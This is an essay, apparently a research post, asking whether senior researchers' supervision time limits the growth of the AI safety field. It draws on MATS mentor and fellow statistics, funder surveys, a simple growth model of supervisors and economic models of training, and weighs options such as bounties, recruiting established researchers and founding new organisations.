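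AI agents probably change which juniors need the least supervision. Fast, accurate programming used to be a good reason to take someone on, but agents can do more and more of it. A fellow who can tell when an agent's experiment is flawed produces more and leaves the mentor less to check. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Such people are harder to identify from an application than good programmers, and training them may take more supervision.

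## Whether senior time is what limits the field

If senior time is what limits the field, programmes should have places that stay empty because nobody is free to supervise, even though they have the money and good applicants to fill them. Adding mentors should also produce more useful research, even with the same juniors and budget.

Senior time is probably not a strict limit on the field. If it were, more juniors alone would add nothing, but Cook and colleagues' study of British research groups suggests that another member still adds about a fifth as much as another leader. It is more plausible that the field would gain more from another supervisor than from spending the same money on fellows, computing or offices, and this weaker claim still matters for funders.

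### Evidence that supervisors are scarce

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with existential risk answered a survey before a private summit. The published summary lists as a point of broad agreement that talent, rather than funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety. That point came from memos attendees wrote, not from the survey questions, and "talent" includes lobbyists, founders and heads of operations as well as people who can supervise research. When the survey asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. One respondent argued that programmes for experienced people who could lead organisations mattered much more than programmes for juniors. The summary is some evidence that money isn't the main limit, but it offers very little evidence about supervision.

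Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, has described in more detail how it turned good people away. Muehlhauser reports in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Twelve did a three-month trial, and Open Philanthropy hired four of them, plus one person who had skipped the trial. Money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since everyone on the trial got a salary, and those who weren't offered a job got three months' severance. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* calls the recruiting a full-year effort.

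This only partly supports the claim about senior time. Muehlhauser explains that much of the analysts' work was new, so nobody had defined it well or could show them a finished example. Staff also needed about two months of the trial to judge most candidates. Another manager holding weekly meetings would not have solved these problems. But writing guides and examples takes time from people who understand the work, and Muehlhauser thought it could take years. Open Philanthropy was mainly short of senior time for deciding what juniors should do. An alignment team without well-posed questions would have the same difficulty, and it would not show up in a count of the senior hours each junior uses.

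The clearest shortage of mentors at MATS was in AI governance. In the comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, a commenter replying for MATS said it had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the two cohorts after winter 2023-24, it approached 25, and seven more expressed interest. MATS had enough money for its summer 2024 plans by then, so mentors were the limit. Governance mentors may not have been scarce across the field, though. The commenter said that other fellowships were already using many governance researchers, and that some might not want to be associated with the alignment community.

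### Evidence that something else was the limit

In winter 2023-24, MATS couldn't pay for all the fellows its mentors wanted, so more mentors would not have helped much. Money was also short outside the main programme, so fifteen people followed Neel Nanda's training phase without a stipend.

More recent figures also suggest that MATS is not short of people willing to mentor. Ryan Kidd, in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), reports that applications to mentor are growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from prospective fellows 1.8-fold. At those rates, the ratio of prospective mentors to prospective fellows rises by about 22% a year. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor for summer 2022, but 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

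Some of the mentors MATS rejects may not be good supervisors. Others may be capable but work in areas that are already well covered, since MATS also wants a mix of research topics. If most of those rejected for other reasons couldn't tell a promising question from a hopeless one, good supervision would be scarce despite so many volunteers. MATS could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many rejected mentors it would have accepted with more money and office space.

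Between winter 2023-24 and summer 2026, the number of MATS mentors rose more than fourfold, while the number of fellows didn't quite double. If a lack of mentors had been limiting MATS, we would expect the number of fellows to have grown more. However, the newer mentors may each have less time, and many now share projects.

Money seems less tight than it was. In winter 2023-24, MATS cut its stipend to $4,800 a month so that it could accept more people. It offered $15,000 and a $12,000 computing budget for the 12-week summer 2026 programme, and offers $6,400 a month and a larger computing budget for winter 2027. If MATS could easily place more fellows, it would have a strong reason to spend some of this money on extra places. It is spending more on each fellow instead, which suggests that something other than money now limits how many it takes. The higher spending could also be because research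 now needs much more computing, or because MATS has to compete harder for the best applicants.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. A shortage of mentors' time isn't obviously the cause. The paper suggests that too few applicants to governance programmes may meet the basic requirements. The MATS mentors who left places empty in winter 2024-25 apparently had time for another fellow but didn't want any of the remaining applicants.

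### How the limit varies

The limiting factor can change within months, as it did at MATS between winter and summer 2024, and it differs between organisations. In interviews by yams and colleagues in 2024, organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money and could manage their people without help. Organisations needed people managers by the time they had about 20 staff. Some of the larger organisations that Teichman covered in late 2025 had room for more juniors but no permission to increase headcount.

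Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Kidd's post that anyone who simply wants the field to grow should join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, because they "can consume tons of talent". He isn't recommending this, because he expects the consequences to be bad in many cases. If the biggest employers do have that much room, senior time limits small and medium-sized organisations much more than it limits them.

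An organisation can also be short of senior people who don't supervise research. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, hiring a good head of operations might let an organisation take on several more researchers, and only a few dozen people worldwide make grants for AI safety. A new research group with a willing supervisor and capable juniors might still wait months for a funding decision.

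The quality of supervision is the hardest part to measure. Habryka believes that the median MATS fellow has got worse over recent cohorts, and that many fellows can't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased. MATS's later analysis found little change in the share of fellows with high ratings over four cohorts, which doesn't clearly support either view. Habryka also cares more about fellows' strategic understanding, while Kidd says that more and more mentors mainly want people who can run experiments well. Someone who shares Habryka's view will think suitable mentors are much scarcer than someone who shares Kidd's does.

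### Supervision as an investment

So far, the number of seniors has been fixed, but some of today's juniors will supervise others later. Suppose each senior supervises *n* juniors a year, a share *p* of those juniors become supervisors *T* years later, and a share *d* of supervisors leave each year. The number of supervisors in year *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*) × *S*(*t* − 1) + *n* × *p* × *S*(*t* − *T*)

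In the long run, the number of supervisors grows only if *n* × *p* is greater than *d*, which means supervisors must train new ones faster than existing ones leave. The delay *T* affects how fast the number grows, but not whether it eventually grows.

In an example with invented numbers, a field starts with 100 seniors and nobody in training. Each senior supervises three juniors a year, 10% of those juniors become seniors, and 10% of seniors leave each year.

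| Years to become a supervisor | Lowest number of supervisors | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 171 | 357 | 16% |
| 4 | 73 | 113 | 190 | 12% |
| 6 | 59 | 59 | 133 | 9% |

Without any training, only 35 of the original 100 supervisors would remain after ten years. Training makes a large difference in every row, but the number of supervisors still falls at first because some leave before any juniors are ready to replace them. Alignment already has people in training, so its number of supervisors should fall less or not at all. If only 3% of juniors became supervisors, the number of supervisors would shrink in the long run, however quickly juniors learned.

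### What alumni figures say about future supervisors

Nobody has published a good estimate of *p*. MATS said when advertising its summer 2026 cohort that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions a summary by Chris Clay that suggests about 80% for several programmes, but both sources advise caution. According to the review, the true share across all the more advanced fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

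The retention rate is an upper limit on *p*, and probably far above it. Someone who spends ten years running experiments for a safety team counts as retained but may never supervise anybody. The 10% who became founders may be a closer estimate, although some founders don't supervise research and many supervisors aren't founders. A programme could estimate *p* directly by asking alumni from four or five years ago how many juniors they supervised in the last year.

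People also enter the field in ways that use little senior time. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal, who funds training and recruitment at Coefficient Giving, argues that someone who spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to work in the field for life nearly doubles their own impact. She notes that this depends on how good the persuader's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade such people.

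Her team's 2023 survey supports the second point. Of 329 people working, or likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, 25% named a university group as one of the four main influences on their careers, and 2% named MATS. The influences mostly date from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started, and the sample wasn't representative. Bergal also warns that because her team ran the survey, people may have been primed to name programmes it funded. Even so, students seem able to do a lot of the recruiting, though turning recruits into supervisors takes senior researchers.

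### Short time horizons

Training is worth less if the most important alignment research has to happen soon. Suppose again that 10% of fellows become seniors after four years, but half of them would have done so anyway. Supervising one fellow then adds 0.05 seniors on average, or 100 hours of senior work in the first year after they qualify. The hours added fall by 10% each year as some seniors leave.

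If the research matters for another ten years, the expected gain is about 470 hours. If it matters for five, the gain is 100 hours, just above the 94 hours that a fellow required, counting money as hours, in the cheaper version of the ten-week example. Almost any further supervision during those four years would turn this into a loss, unless the fellow also produced useful research. If the research matters for only four years, the expected gain from the training is zero.

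The median respondent to the February 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of jobs by 2033. If human research stopped mattering then, a fellow who started now would have about three useful years as a senior, and the expected gain would be about 270 hours. But senior judgement may still be needed after most jobs can be automated, and many respondents expected a different date.

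Most people don't know the horizon, so it may be more realistic to assume a yearly chance that the work stops mattering. With a 5% chance each year, the gain in the same example is about 560 hours, and with a 20% chance it is about 150 hours. Someone who believes the chance is closer to 20% should put more weight on what a fellow can produce during the programme. They should also prefer fellows who are nearly ready to supervise, because shortening *T* helps most when time is short.

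### Why organisations may train too few people

Becker's theory suggests that an organisation will train too little if others get much of the benefit. Glance, Hogg and Huberman, in *Training and Turnover in Organizations*, add a reason why a whole industry can get stuck training too little.

In their model, employees who receive training produce more as they learn, and keep only part of the gain if they move to another firm. Managers believe that other firms will tend to copy their decisions. A manager therefore trains only when the share of firms already training is above

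(*N* × *C* − *G*) / (*H* × *α* × (*G* − *C*))

Here *N* is the number of firms, *C* is the cost of training an employee for one period, and *G* is how quickly training raises output, allowing for employees who do less than their share of the work. *H* is how far ahead the manager looks, which depends on how long employees stay, and *α* is how often the manager reconsiders.

Suppose *N* is 10, *C* is 0.2, *G* is 0.5 and *α* is 1. If *H* is 10, a manager trains only when more than half of firms do. If employees stay half as long, *H* falls to 5 and the threshold reaches 100%, so nobody trains. Doubling the number of firms while *H* stays at 10 has the same effect. Glance and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, but their simulations show the same pattern. In some runs, all the firms end up training and productivity rises steadily, while in others training never spreads and productivity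 stays low. Chance partly determines which happens, and a small increase in training can lead to very rapid growth.

Alignment organisations should have less of this problem than ordinary firms, because many of them want the whole field to succeed. A nonprofit that trains someone who then joins another safety team may consider the training a success, but probably not if its best people keep leaving for companies that pay more. When 23 fellows were asked in winter 2023-24 which employers they wanted at a career fair, their top choices were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Donors can reduce the problem by paying for training, as they do at MATS, but the time mentors spend still comes largely out of their own research.

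### Fewer junior jobs now, fewer seniors later

AI may reduce the future supply of seniors by taking over the work juniors used to learn from. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm in which AI first takes over well-documented tasks. Juniors did most of these, so the firm needs fewer juniors, with a low point in 2027. In the model, juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks that AI doesn't yet cover, and there are fewer of these every year.

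In the main version of the model, the firm has too few seniors from 2032 onward. It loses no output before then, but loses 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. A manager who looks three years ahead would therefore see the savings from cutting junior training long before any of the lost output.

The share of juniors in the firm eventually rises, from 58% to 66% by 2035, because juniors using AI take over work that seniors used to do. A firm can therefore have plenty of juniors and still train too few seniors. The same could happen on a fellowship if fellows publish papers by having agents run standard experiments but never have to decide whether a question is worth asking. Catrinescu proposes giving juniors some of the work AI can't do and making them answerable for the results. This probably takes more supervision at first.

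The dates are uncertain because Catrinescu assumes the speed of adoption and describes the rate at which AI absorbs expert judgement as the model's least certain input. Job postings fit the general direction. In May 2026, entry-level postings on the job site Indeed were 7.5% lower than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher. But the OECD thinks language models have played only a limited part in young people's difficulties, and the European Central Bank mostly blames a weak economy.

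### Recruiting established researchers

A field can get supervisors faster by recruiting people who already supervise research elsewhere. In the growth example, ten fellows produce one supervisor after four years, which takes the equivalent of about 940 senior hours when money is counted as hours. If persuading one established professor to change topic takes less than that, recruitment is the better use of resources. The professor may also bring a whole research group.

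*Industrializing a small field* (2026) argues that funders have done little of this. It gives the example of Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, two cryptographers whose model of cheating is now widely used in research on verifying AI agreements. It reports no public sign that an AI safety funder had approached them to do more. It mentions one partial exception, a British programme that funds several cryptographers, mostly for other problems.

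It is less clear how quickly an experienced person can adapt. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) suggests choosing people by their track record, inviting them to a short workshop and paying for their move. It argues that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could teach them enough about AI safety. One commenter was sceptical, except perhaps for operations jobs, and thought some obstacles usefully filter out people who aren't committed. The 2024 interviews by yams and colleagues suggest that good experimenters from other fields need six months or more of learning, and that people who can create new research directions are almost impossible to hire from outside.

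Experienced people also have more to lose, since joining a three-month fellowship means leaving a secure job for a lower income and no promise of work afterwards. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who called entering AI safety their most complicated career move. Recruiting research groups to work on alignment in their current jobs avoids this, but the professor leading each group would still need to learn which alignment problems matter, probably from the few people who are already short of time.

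### Research bounties

Boyd Kane wants funders to offer prizes for answers to specific research questions, a proposal that *Industrializing a small field* also discusses. Anyone could attempt a question without first finding a mentor. The prizes would also show newcomers which questions experienced researchers consider worth several months of work.

The main difficulty with a bounty is checking the answers. If a senior researcher spends 5 hours writing a question and 3 hours on each of 15 submissions, the bounty takes 50 hours of senior time and may not produce one good answer. The fellow in the ten-week example took 35 to 45 hours, but also cost $40,800. An experienced MATS mentor objected that mentoring would probably lead to more research per hour. It is also hard to write a question that is precise enough to judge and still captures something important.

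Kane suggested paying according to whether the paper later gets enough citations, but this favours people with good connections and could take a year. People who need a salary also can't work for months on the chance of a prize. Bounties therefore seem best suited to questions whose answers a computer can check, such as a proof or an attack that defeats a particular safeguard. The senior researcher might then spend only the 5 hours it takes to write the question.

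### Founding more organisations

Kidd thinks the field mainly lacks training programmes and founders. He estimates that deployed research talent is growing by only 25% a year. At that rate the field would be about six times as large in eight years, well short of the 10 to 100 times he wants. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs a training programme. In autumn 2026, MATS ran its first track for people who want to found organisations or help build the field.

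A new organisation doesn't by itself create senior time. If its founder supervised five people on their old team and supervises five at the new organisation, the field gains no supervision and has to pay for another office. The gain is larger if the founder used to work alone, or if headcount rules stopped their old employer from giving them juniors.

Letting inexperienced researchers found organisations avoids taking seniors from existing teams, but it brings other risks. In the comments on the winter 2023-24 retrospective, Neel Nanda was quite sceptical of the idea because succeeding is so hard. Habryka worries that many such founders would end up selling vaguely safety-related training environments to AI companies, which he thinks would probably make things worse. Money was also an obstacle in 2024. One commenter knew of many MATS alumni who had found it very hard to raise funds for new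 projects. Another thought a founder could reasonably raise $300,000, enough for three people and their computing for about nine months. Someone replied that the amount was reasonable, if on the low side, but questioned whether it was easy to raise.

Funders could judge a new organisation partly by how many juniors it is supervising well two years after it starts, minus the number its founders would have supervised well anyway. By that measure, an organisation with one senior and eight neglected juniors might do worse than if its founder had stayed in their old job and supervised three.
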